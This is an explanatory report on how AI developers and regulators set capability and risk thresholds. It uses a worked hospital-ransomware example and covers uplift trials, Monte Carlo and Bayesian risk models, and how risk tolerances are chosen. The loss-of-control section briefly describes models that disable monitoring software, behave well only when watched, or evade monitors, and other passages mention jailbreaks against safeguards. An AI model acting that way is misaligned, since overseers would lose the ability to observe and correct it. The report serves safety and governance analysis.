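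One of the cybersecurity outcomes, similar to the hospital case, is that AI makes it much easier or cheaper to carry out a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the scenario, attackers break into an organisation with security typical of its kind, perhaps to demand a ransom, and spend much less time or money than they would without frontier AI. Meta lists capabilities that would enable this, including mapping a complex network faster than a professional and carrying out a whole intrusion without setting off alarms.

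Meta first tests the model on simple challenges, such as breaking into one vulnerable machine. It measures the chance that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" and needs no further cyber tests of this kind. If it scores 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. In the harder tests, the model might attack a network of several machines with standard defences, or try to automate a step that currently holds attackers back. For example, Meta would confirm the "high" rating if, in ten attempts, the model completed one attack on a corporate-scale network without triggering any alerts.

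The first test is deliberately sensitive. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, a model needs to succeed in only about 13% of single attempts to score 75%. The example for the harder test is less cautious because an attack that sets off an alert would not count, even though it could still harm a hospital if nobody responds to the alert in time.

Meta also tries to find the upper limit of what a model can do. It usually tests a version without safeguards and supplies suitable tools. If outsiders will be able to train the model further, Meta first trains it on relevant tasks itself. These precautions serve the same purpose as a safety margin, but Meta does not state how far below the danger level its 75% is.

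### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

In its first framework, Meta (2025) reserved the top rating for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The 2026 version relies mainly on whether a model could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta defines substantially contributing as being a material factor in the outcome, and uniquely enabling as being an essential controlling factor.

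| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical rating | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Measure | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High rating | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
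| Measure | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |

The old test for the critical rating was hard to meet. The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework*, objected that "uniquely" did not make clear whether Meta's model would count if another company's model or a small group of human experts could do the same. The Center also pointed out that a model had to have all the enabling capabilities, so one that helped with a single important step would not meet the test.

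In the hospital example, a model that gives perfect help with reaching the records, but none with getting into the network, raises the success rate from 2% to 20%. Under the 2025 test, it would not be rated critical, even though it makes attacks ten times as likely to succeed. Meta reasoned at the time that any essential part of the pathway that a model did not enable would remain a barrier. This is true when nobody can do that part unaided, but in the example a fifth of the criminals already get into the network without help.

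The new wording therefore lowers the threshold, mostly at the top level. The high level changes less because a model could already be rated high in 2025 for providing significant uplift.

Meta's 2026 version also excludes general-purpose AI from the tools it compares the model with. In the 2025 version, an outcome counted as new if nobody could achieve it with "existing tools and resources", which could include a rival's model. The change reduces the danger of risk creep, because a rival's model no longer makes Meta's own contribution look smaller.

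The target in the 2025 cybersecurity scenario was a fully patched network with the best available protection, so an attack on a hospital with outdated software would not have fitted. In the 2026 scenario, the target needs only the protection typical of its kind of organisation.

The threshold is now easier to cross, but the response to crossing it is milder. "Stop development" has become "develop with mitigations", and "do not release" has become "deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than these labels suggest, because in 2025 Meta could already resume work or release a model once it had reduced the risk enough. But a pause is no longer the expected response to a critical rating, as it was then. The strictness of the new version therefore depends on how effective Meta's safeguards have to be.

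Meta's illustrative standard for biological weapons uses BioTIER, which tests whether models refuse to give information that could support weapons development. A model must respond safely to at least 80% of requests, and to at least 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks on its safeguards. Meta says it may raise these figures for more capable models and will also consider resistance to the latest known attacks. It gives no calculation of how much a 40% refusal rate would hinder someone trying to make a weapon.

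### Thresholds for loss of control

The procedure becomes harder when nobody can list the harms. A model that escapes human control might cause damage in ways its developer cannot foresee. Meta therefore treats the failure of a control as the outcome, reasoning that many routes to catastrophe involve the same few controls failing. One such outcome is that the company can no longer tell before deployment whether a model is safe. Another is that it can no longer monitor the model in use, perhaps because the model disables the monitoring software or learns to behave well only when watched.

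Meta uses simple tests, which it calls capability checkpoints, to decide when a model needs closer study. One checkpoint is whether the model can consistently complete software tasks that take a human professional at least two hours. Another is whether it can do a second, competing task without getting noticeably worse at the first, since a model would need this skill to do something harmful while appearing to work normally. If a model reaches either checkpoint, Meta tests whether it can do the research work of a senior engineer, or detect and get around a monitoring system.

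For the harder tests, Meta can look for signs that AI progress as a whole is speeding up, rather than judge the model's research skills directly. It would count progress as substantially faster if, within 18 months and in several fields, models reached the top of at least two new benchmarks per field within six months of each benchmark's publication.

This approach produces thresholds that a developer can test, but it leaves out the last part of the pathway. Meta assumes that permanent loss of control of a powerful system would eventually lead to catastrophic harm. It does not estimate how likely or how large that harm would be, so the threshold cannot be compared with a risk tolerance. The checkpoints can also go out of date. Some agents METR studied in early 2026 could complete software projects that take experts weeks, so a two-hour task probably no longer distinguishes between frontier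 models, although it is still a reason to run the harder tests on all of them.

OpenAI has proposed basing industry-wide limits on a similar idea. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. It suggests measuring models partly by perplexity, or how well they predict the next piece of text. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before building more powerful systems.

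Perplexity would be convenient because it is a single number, but like training compute, it reflects a model's general ability and not what the model can do in a particular scenario. Two models with equal perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to deceive a monitor. To set a limit, someone would first have to show at what perplexity monitoring begins to fail.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

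OpenAI's criteria for the risks it tracks closely resemble Meta's, and OpenAI says Meta's first framework informed them. OpenAI adds a fifth criterion, that evaluations must be able to measure capabilities closely related to the harm. It also defines severe harm numerically, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

For each area, OpenAI publishes a capability threshold next to the harm that justifies it. A "high" capability significantly increases an existing danger, and a "critical" one creates a new kind of danger. The high threshold for cybersecurity comes from looking for the obstacle that currently limits harm, because a model crosses it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The thresholds for AI that improves itself are more specific. A model reaches the high threshold if its effect is equivalent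 to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to the researchers' 2024 baseline. One sign of a critical capability is that the model produces a new generation of AI models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained over several months.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the critical level. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

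Biological weapons offer the best comparison between companies, because most start from the same obstacle. Making such a weapon takes expertise that few people have, and a model might supply it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) collected the companies' wording as of May 2025:

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Help that crosses the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
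| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful assistance that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | The tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic background in science or engineering | Significant assistance in obtaining, producing or deploying weapons | The online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with few resources | Significant assistance with scientific protocols that substantially increases their ability to cause a mass-casualty event | Not specified |

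CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Anthropic's wording was the most useful for designing a test because Anthropic also specified that the attackers had funding and up to a year to work. Google DeepMind left those details open but was the only one of the three to include the size of the harm.

The same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, because help that was available online in 2023 but not in 2021 would count only towards OpenAI's. Both companies also had thresholds for helping actors more capable than novices. Anthropic's higher threshold, CBRN-4, covered models that would substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and OpenAI's critical threshold covered models that would help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat.

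All the companies in the Frontier Model Forum's survey described the amount of help needed to reach the threshold as "significant", "meaningful", "material" or something similar. The Forum acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgement as a result, and that the results are hard to compare. It also warns that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, because an attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore wants developers to use the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

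The Forum recommends testing whether a model is significantly better than existing resources at several tasks, including thinking of ideas for weapons, acquiring materials, solving problems with laboratory protocols, helping to release a weapon and carrying out biological research without human help. It remains unclear which combination of results would show that a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores in advance for its automated tests, but a group of company leaders considers all the evidence before recommending whether the model has reached the threshold. They can use this discretion to correct for a faulty test or to explain away an unwelcome result.

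### Measuring uplift against a threshold

An uplift trial can replace a word such as "significant" with a measurement. Suppose the hospital developer recruits 150 novices with about the same skills as the criminals, gives each an employee's account in a simulated hospital network, and randomly selects 75 to have the model's help. The threshold is a rise of 20 percentage points in the share who reach the records, from 10% to 30%. Before the trial, the developer writes down that it will count the model as below the threshold only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rise is under 20 points.

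Eight of the 75 people without the model (10.7%) reach the records, compared with 15 of the 75 with it (20%), a rise of 9.3 points. The upper bound on that rise is about 19 points, so the model is just below the threshold. But it has reached the 20% warning level, so the developer should start building safeguards.

The same result would not be statistically significant, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 21. A press release could truthfully report "no significant uplift", and readers might conclude that the model was harmless. The upper bound is more useful for a safety decision because it shows how much uplift the trial has not ruled out.

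A smaller trial might rule out very little. If each group has 20 people, and two succeed without the model and four succeed with it, the success rate rises by 10 percentage points, but the upper bound on the rise is about 28 points. The developer could not claim that the model was below the threshold, even though the success rates are almost the same as before.

The wording of the threshold also matters. A rise from 10% to 30% is a tripling, but if the developer had written "the model must not triple the success rate", the larger trial would not have shown that the model met the threshold, because the upper bound on the ratio is about 3.7. The ratio is harder to estimate because only eight people succeeded without the model, so the success rate in that group is uncertain.

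The developer also has to decide what the comparison group may use. Meta defines an uplift study as one in which this group has existing resources, including existing AI models. Such a study measures what a new model adds beyond existing ones, whereas Meta's cybersecurity scenarios use a world without frontier AI as the baseline. A trial could therefore find little uplift from a model that contributes substantially to one of the scenarios. Adding a third group with no AI would let the developer measure uplift against both baselines.

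Even a large trial covers only one part of the pathway. Recruits who can reach the records in a simulation may fail in a real hospital with staff watching. They may also try less hard than criminals who expect a ransom. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including expert red-teaming and automated tests, because a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

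### What the law requires

Companies wrote their first frameworks voluntarily, but some laws now refer to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes two. The EU AI Act places obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and to include models used only internally. Developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework.

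The California rule gives thresholds legal weight, but it may encourage companies to write vague ones. A regulator can check whether the hospital developer kept a promise to apply safeguards once the success rate reaches 30%, but if the promise applies when the model provides "significant" help, the developer can argue that the threshold was never reached. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

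### Vague thresholds and missing derivations

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

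The scores most relevant to thresholds are those for analysing and evaluating risk. The median score in this area was 17%, and even a combination of all the best practices would have scored only 39%, the lowest of the four areas. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

Stelling and colleagues want each company to put a number on a level of danger, such as the share of novices who reach the hospital records with the model's help, and another on how well its safeguards must work once a model reaches that level. The company should also explain publicly why the second number keeps the risk within its tolerance. Without that explanation, an outsider may be able to check whether the company has followed its rule but not whether the rule is any good.

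The percentages show whether commitments were present in the documents, not how good they were, and a company may do more in practice than it writes down. The scoring involved judgement, and the benchmark came from earlier work led by co-author Siméon Campos. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study predates Meta's 2026 framework, which contains more numbers than the first version.

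Developers have reasons for avoiding numerical thresholds. In 2025, Meta said that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to provide definitive quantitative measures of uplift, so senior managers would make the final assessment with expert advice. A precise threshold can also create false confidence if the test behind it is poor, or tempt a company to train its model to stay just below the limit. Companies also need to be able to respond to new dangers that no published number covers.

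These are good reasons to revise numbers and combine them with judgement, but weaker reasons to have no numbers at all. A company can put a wide margin around an uncertain measurement and treat its number as a minimum standard that managers may tighten but not relax. Meta's own 75% figure for simple cyber challenges shows that a developer can publish a provisional number before the science is settled.

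Security is a better reason for secrecy. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security. But most of a derivation is safe to publish. The hospital developer could release the 30% threshold, the 10% baseline and its reasons for the ten-point margin without explaining how to get from an employee's account to the patient records.

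## Calculating a risk limit and working back to a capability level

The hospital developer set its threshold at the point where criminal groups using the model reach the patient records in 30% of attempts, but no calculation supports that number yet. The developer can check it by working backwards from the tolerance of $3 million of added harm a year.

### From $3 million to a success rate

In the hospital formula, added harm is N × s × u × H, where u is the uplift in percentage points. Setting the added harm equal to the tolerance, T, and solving for u gives the largest uplift the developer can permit:

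u = T / (N × s × H)

With 200 attempts a year, $5 million of harm per success and no safeguards, u is 3 / (200 × 1 × 5), or 0.3 percentage points. The model may raise the success rate from 2% to 2.3% and no further. If safeguards let only 10% of attempts get help, the permitted uplift is 3 points. Other assumptions change it again:

| Assumption | Attempts | s | Harm per success | Permitted uplift (points) |
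|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 200 | 100% | $5 million | 0.3 |
| Safeguards just meet their requirement | 200 | 10% | $5 million | 3 |
| Attempts double | 400 | 10% | $5 million | 1.5 |
| One success in 100 shuts down a region | 200 | 10% | about $10 million | 1.5 |
| Attackers share a jailbreak that nobody closes | 200 | 57% | $5 million | 0.5 |

The row for doubled attempts assumes that they double for reasons unrelated to the model. If the model causes the extra 200 attempts, four of them succeed even at the old 2% rate and cause $20 million of harm. This exceeds the tolerance even if the model doesn't raise the success rate at all, because 30 extra attempts at the old rate would be enough to use up the whole tolerance.

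The developer still has to turn the permitted uplift into a capability it can test. In the earlier derivation, 20% of attempts get into the network without AI. If the model helps only with the next step, reaching the records, the overall success rate is 20% of the success rate at that step. An overall rate of 2.3% therefore requires a success rate of 11.5% at the records step, and an overall rate of 5% requires 25%.

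The 30% threshold is therefore too high. A model just below it would add almost $40 million of harm a year without safeguards and almost $4 million with them. To keep 30% as the limit for a safeguarded model, the developer would have to reduce s to 7.5%, which takes 39 clean attempts to demonstrate.

The model needs safeguards at 11.5%, but this is so close to the 10% baseline that an uplift trial could hardly detect the difference. Even if the model gave no help, the developer would need about 5,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 1.5 points. It is more practical to put safeguards on any model that might help, and to use 25% as the level at which those safeguards are no longer enough.

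### Ranges instead of single numbers

Nobody knows any of these inputs exactly. Suppose the developer's analysts are 90% sure of each of the following ranges:

| Input | Best guess | 90% range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 100 to 400 | 18% |
| Share that get help (s) | 10% | 5% to 20% | 18% |
| Uplift | 3 points | 1 to 9 points | 46% |
| Harm per success | $5 million | $2.5 million to $10 million | 18% |

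A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of yearly harm. If the inputs are independent and follow lognormal distributions, in which a value is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it, the median result is $3 million and 90% of results lie between $0.6 million and $15 million.

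The best guesses multiply to exactly $3 million, but the average result is $4.9 million because the high results exceed the middle one by much more than the low results fall short of it. If the tolerance applies to the average, the best guess for uplift can be at most 1.8 points instead of 3. A regulator who wants to be 95% confident that added harm is below $3 million could allow only 0.6 points.

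Doubling any of the four inputs doubles the estimated harm, so the input that matters most is the one with the most uncertain estimate. Here that is uplift, whose highest value is nine times its lowest, compared with four times for each of the others. But even if a trial measured uplift perfectly, the estimated harm would still range from $0.9 million to $10 million.

This distribution describes uncertainty about the long-run average, not how much individual years vary. Under the best-guess estimates, the model causes an average of 0.6 extra successful attacks a year. In 55% of years there would be none, and in 12% there would be at least two, adding $10 million or more of harm. A body that cares about bad years has to set a separate limit for them.

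### How the December 2025 method estimates the inputs

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives a procedure for estimating inputs like these. Like the hospital formula, the procedure multiplies attempts, chance of success and damage. But it counts attackers and attempts per attacker separately, to show whether AI attracts new criminals or lets existing ones work faster.

The modellers break an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did, and the modellers multiply these estimates to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If either of two independent methods, A and B, would be enough for a step, the chance that the step succeeds is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

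To estimate the effect of AI, the modellers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The modellers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For each task, they asked experts to imagine that it was the hardest one a model could reliably solve, and to estimate the chance that a given kind of attacker with that model would complete a step. The answers link benchmark scores to risk, so the modellers can estimate the risk from a later model without starting again.

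For each question, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates. This process is slow, and for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, each expert had to give 50 such sets of estimates. The modellers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

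The simulation draws all its values from one expert at a time, so a pessimist's estimates stay together instead of mixing with an optimist's. To test one of the experts who reviewed their baseline figures, the modellers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This shows that he could recognise badly wrong numbers, but not that the other nine were accurate.

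Because experts' time was scarce, the modellers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates in the roles of five invented security experts. On the scenario that human experts had also estimated, its probabilities for the attack steps were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times larger than the model's. The modellers therefore warn that the AI estimates of total risk may be too low.

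To set a limit for a scenario, the modellers work out what share of a wider category of harm it represents, then scale down the tolerance for the whole category by that share. If a regulator tolerates $30 million a year of added harm from all AI-assisted extortion, and hospital attacks of this kind make up a tenth of that category, the limit for the hospital scenario is $3 million a year. The developer then calculates how strong its safeguards must be to stay within that limit, and compares the answer with test results. The scaling works only if AI helps about as much in the scenarios that nobody modelled as in the one that was.

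### What the nine models found

The best AI models of October 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose further for hypothetical models that could solve every task in both benchmarks. At the October 2025 level, amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase.

The estimated harm fell in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. One explanation is that AI tools can mislead or slow down skilled attackers. The other is that the estimates are flawed, because the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. In the hospital example, removing all the uncertainty would reduce the average from $4.9 million to $3 million without making anyone safer.

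No single input accounted for most of the change across the nine scenarios. The modellers divided each change among the inputs by comparing the logarithms of their increases. For example, if AI doubles the number of attempted attacks on hospitals and raises the success rate from 2% to 5%, total harm rises fivefold. The success rate accounts for 57% of that change and the number of attempts for 43%. In the nine models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because criminals who attack more often risk attracting the police.

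*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. It assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which is the same as setting s to 100%, so a developer would have to add the effect of its own safeguards. Its "state of the art" is also out of date, because the models that broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in 2026 were much more capable than those of October 2025.

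### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities for the second depend on the value of the first. The arrows can't form a loop. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Someone who learns the value of one node can use the rules of probability to update the probabilities for the others.

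The December 2025 method uses a simple network of this kind. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such networks a basis for companies' cyber thresholds. It argues that thresholds should be quantitative, so that a developer can tell when it is approaching one, and that networks can help combine different kinds of evidence and keep the estimate up to date.

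In the hospital case, a network can show how an attacker's skill links the steps of an attack. Suppose a fifth of the attempts come from skilled groups, who get into the hospital's systems 60% of the time and, once inside, reach the records 15% of the time. For the other groups, the figures are 10% and 2.5%. Overall, 20% of attempts get in. An analyst who ignored skill would multiply that 20% by the average group's chance of reaching the records from inside, 5%, and get 1%. But 60% of the attempts that get in come from skilled groups, so the true rate at the second step is 10% and the overall success rate is 2%, twice the analyst's estimate.

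A network also lets the developer update its estimate as evidence arrives. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model gives strong help, raising the success rate to 5%, and a 70% chance that it gives none. It tests the model on a simulated hospital network. A model that gives strong help would pass 80% of the time, and one that gives none would pass 10% of the time. With s at 10%, the estimates change as follows:

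| Evidence | Chance that the model gives strong help | Expected added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% | $0.9 million |
| The model fails the test | 9% | $0.3 million |
| The model passes the test | 77% | $2.3 million |
| It passes, and attempts double for other reasons | 77% | $4.6 million |

Neither the passed test nor the doubled number of attempts would alone push the expected harm above $3 million, but together they do. A threshold based only on the model's test result would not account for this combined effect.

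Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get passwords or access. They do not propose a single definitive threshold. They break the threat into measurable variables, and the effects they consider include how realistic the messages are, how well attackers tailor them to the victim, how many they send, and how well AI-based defences stop them.

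New incidents may also change the structure of a network. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with little technical skill who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the old link between an attacker's skill and the complexity of an attack no longer holds. In the hospital network, an analyst would have to let the model's help weaken the effect of skill as well as raise each group's chance of success.

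### Objections and the modellers' replies

A figure such as $4.9 million looks like a measurement, even if every input is a guess. The modellers accept that their estimates are very uncertain, but argue that explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Numerical forecasts are also easier to test. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses don't change, the modellers have to re-examine it, whereas almost any outcome could fit a forecast of "significantly" more damage. One of their models predicts that extortion attacks per group will rise substantially once AI can solve every BountyBench task, and they expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice.

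Nuclear regulation gives this reply some support. The first systematic study of reactor risk in the United States, published in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and in 1979 regulators withdrew part of their endorsement. But it had identified relatively small failures as major contributors to accident risk, and a small failure led to the accident at Three Mile Island later in 1979. A rough model can find a weak point even if its total is unreliable. That is a good reason to use the hospital model to choose which safeguard to improve, but it doesn't justify approving a release because the estimate is $2.9 million instead of $3.1 million.

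The inputs may also be correlated. A model that helps criminals succeed more often may attract more of them, and an expert who underestimates one input may underestimate the rest. If the logarithms of every pair of inputs in the hospital simulation have a correlation of 0.5, the average added harm rises from $4.9 million to $9.7 million, and the top of the 90% range rises from $15 million to $37 million.

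The modellers reply that they already include some of these links, because the experts estimate each step assuming success at the previous one and the same benchmark score. They could add others, such as a node for the attacker's skill. But every link needs another estimate, and experts may know even less about how strongly two inputs are related than about the inputs themselves. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that it leaves out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Adding some of the missing links would lower the estimated harm, since hospitals that lose a lot of money to criminals would probably spend more on defence.

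Experts may also picture different scenarios for the same question. One may imagine criminals emailing a nurse, and another may imagine them breaking in through an old server. Averaging their estimates for each step can produce a result that matches neither attack. The modellers recognise that splitting an attack into smaller steps can make this worse. They try to limit the problem by wording questions precisely, discussing the first estimates, keeping the same experts throughout, and leaving a step whole when splitting it would add more error than it removes. Even with these precautions, one expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

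Experts could instead estimate the total yearly harm directly, allowing for anything they think matters, including reactions by attackers and defenders that the formula omits. But if their totals differ, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the facts or have different attacks in mind. Asking them to estimate both the individual steps and the total would help, because a large gap between the total calculated from the steps and the direct estimate would show that the model is missing something or that the experts haven't thought through the details.

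### Finding a limit when probabilities are disputed

When experts can't agree on a probability distribution for an important input, analysts can use robust decision making, a method developed at RAND. They test a policy under many combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the policy and see whether it fails less often or only in less plausible conditions.

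Suppose the hospital developer plans to release its model with the current safeguards, and counts the plan as a failure if added harm exceeds $3 million a year. Its analysts take the low, middle and high values for each input from the table of ranges and run all 81 combinations. They then repeat the runs with safeguards five times as strong, so that s is 1%, 2% or 4%.

| Uplift | Failures with current safeguards | Failures with stronger safeguards |
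|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| 3 points | 10 of 27 | 1 of 27 |
| 9 points | 23 of 27 | 10 of 27 |

With the current safeguards, an uplift of nine points is safe only if two of the other three inputs are at their low values and the third is no higher than its middle value. The experts can therefore concentrate on whether nine points is realistic, without having to agree on a probability for every level of uplift. The developer can watch for signs that the model is getting close to nine points.

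Developers can use the same runs to set a limit on uplift. In the worst combination of the other inputs, the current safeguards keep added harm within the tolerance only if uplift is below about 0.4 points. With the stronger safeguards, the limit is almost 1.9 points. If the model helps only with reaching the records, this limit corresponds to a success rate of about 19% at that step. A developer that wanted a threshold to hold across every combination could use 19% instead of the 25% calculated from the best guesses.

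The current safeguards fail in 37 of the 81 combinations, but this doesn't mean that they have a 46% chance of failing, because the analysts chose which values to try. If they had included 800 attempts a year, the safeguards would have failed in a larger share of the combinations. Setting a limit that holds in every combination may also mean spending a lot to guard against one that is almost impossible. The method reduces the number of probabilities people have to agree on, but someone still has to judge which conditions are worth protecting against.

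### Where the tolerance comes from

All these calculations start with $3 million, a number that a responsible body has to choose. Koessler and colleagues describe three main ways regulators choose an acceptable level of risk: looking at the risks people already take, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits.

Some regulators have looked at everyday activities such as driving, which gives a realistic idea of how much risk people tolerate. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while a hospital patient has no say in whether a company releases an AI model.

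Most regulators appear to have borrowed limits from other industries or countries. Many use the same limit, a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual. Borrowing is quick and makes a limit easier to defend, but it assumes that the benefits are comparable. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, which also generates electricity. General-purpose AI has no equally obvious comparison.

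Few regulators have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators estimated aviation's benefit to society per death, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work well for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

Cost-benefit reasoning is easier to apply to a particular safeguard. Suppose the hospital developer could cut s from 10% to 5% for $1 million a year. This would prevent $1.5 million of harm, so it would be worth doing even though the developer already meets the tolerance. Cutting s again, to 2.5%, would cost another $2 million and prevent only $750,000 of harm.

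The law may still require the second improvement. Under a principle that originated in Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, companies have to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Regulators typically take this to mean that a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Whether $2 million is grossly disproportionate to $750,000 is a matter of judgement. Many industries combine this principle with an upper limit on risk that companies may not exceed, whatever the cost.

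Laws and regulations can also treat some harms as worse than their size suggests. US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit for an accident that kills 100 people is 100 times stricter than for one that kills ten, although only ten times as many people die. In the hospital case, the same rule would require a $500 million regional shutdown to be 10,000 times less likely than a $5 million attack. A single limit on average yearly harm would not include this extra weight for some harms.

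Public deliberation lets the people who would bear the risk help decide how much is acceptable. US nuclear regulators have used public consultations when setting limits. A similar consultation on the hospital model could include patients, staff and taxpayers, who might care more about cancelled operations than about dollars. They might still disagree, and someone with legal authority would have to set the limit.

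Running more scenarios would not settle the tolerance either, because scenarios don't measure it. Suppose the developer knew that its model would cause exactly 0.6 extra successful attacks a year. A patient whose operation was cancelled and a researcher who used the model to develop a drug could both accept that figure and still disagree about whether to release the model.

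## Choosing between the two uses and keeping them apart

Before the hospital developer invites anyone to an exercise, it has to decide whether to test a safeguard or set a threshold. The choice depends on whether a responsible body has agreed on a tolerance, whether the threat model will stay the same long enough, whether there is a safeguard to test, and who will be responsible for the result.

### Four conditions

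If thirty attempts on the hospital safeguard all fail to get the model's help, the upper bound on s, the share of attempts that get help, is 9.5%. Nobody can say whether that is good enough without a tolerance for s. If none has been set, the developer can use scenarios to help the responsible body choose one. With the original model, an s of 5% means $1.5 million of added harm a year, 10% means $3 million and 20% means $6 million. Once the body has decided which of these it can accept, the developer has a requirement to test against.

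The threat model has to last as long as the decision that depends on it. If the developer tests its safeguard every six months, but criminals are likely to get much better tools within two months, a pass will be out of date long before the next test. The developer can test against today's criminals and put an expiry date on the result, rather than wait for the threat to settle down, which in AI may never happen. It can also run separate exercises with stronger imagined attackers to find out how much criminals would have to improve before the safeguard needed replacing.

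The safeguard also has to exist in the form customers will get, because a pass for a half-built monitoring system would apply only to the prototype.

The owner of a test result must be able to hold back the model, or a failed test will change nothing. The owner of a threshold needs the authority to accept harm on behalf of the people exposed to it. The developer's head of security could own the test but shouldn't decide how many cancelled operations are acceptable. The European officials in the FlowGPT exercises were senior enough to own a decision, but they had no agreed response triggers, so they could neither pass nor fail.

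These conditions also affect which kind of exercise to run. Elizabeth Bartels, a war-game designer then at RAND, argues in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016) that war games help most while the nature of a problem is still unclear, because once the people in charge are fairly sure of their approach, new ideas come too late to change it. She also advises anyone who wants a number to use another method. A game might show that criminals would switch from hospitals to clinics with weaker defences, but the limit on how often criminals may reach the patient records has to come from trials and calculations.

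### How the designs differ

| | Testing a safeguard | Setting a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | The hardest plausible attacks in the threat model | Cases below, near and above the likely threshold |
| Participants | Skilled attackers and the people who operate the safeguard | Also the people who would bear the harm and those who would have to obey the limit |
| Changes during the exercise | None | Allowed between runs, with a record of each |
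| A successful attack | Can refute the claim under test | Adds one observation to an estimate |
| Costliest error | Passing an inadequate safeguard | Setting the limit too high |

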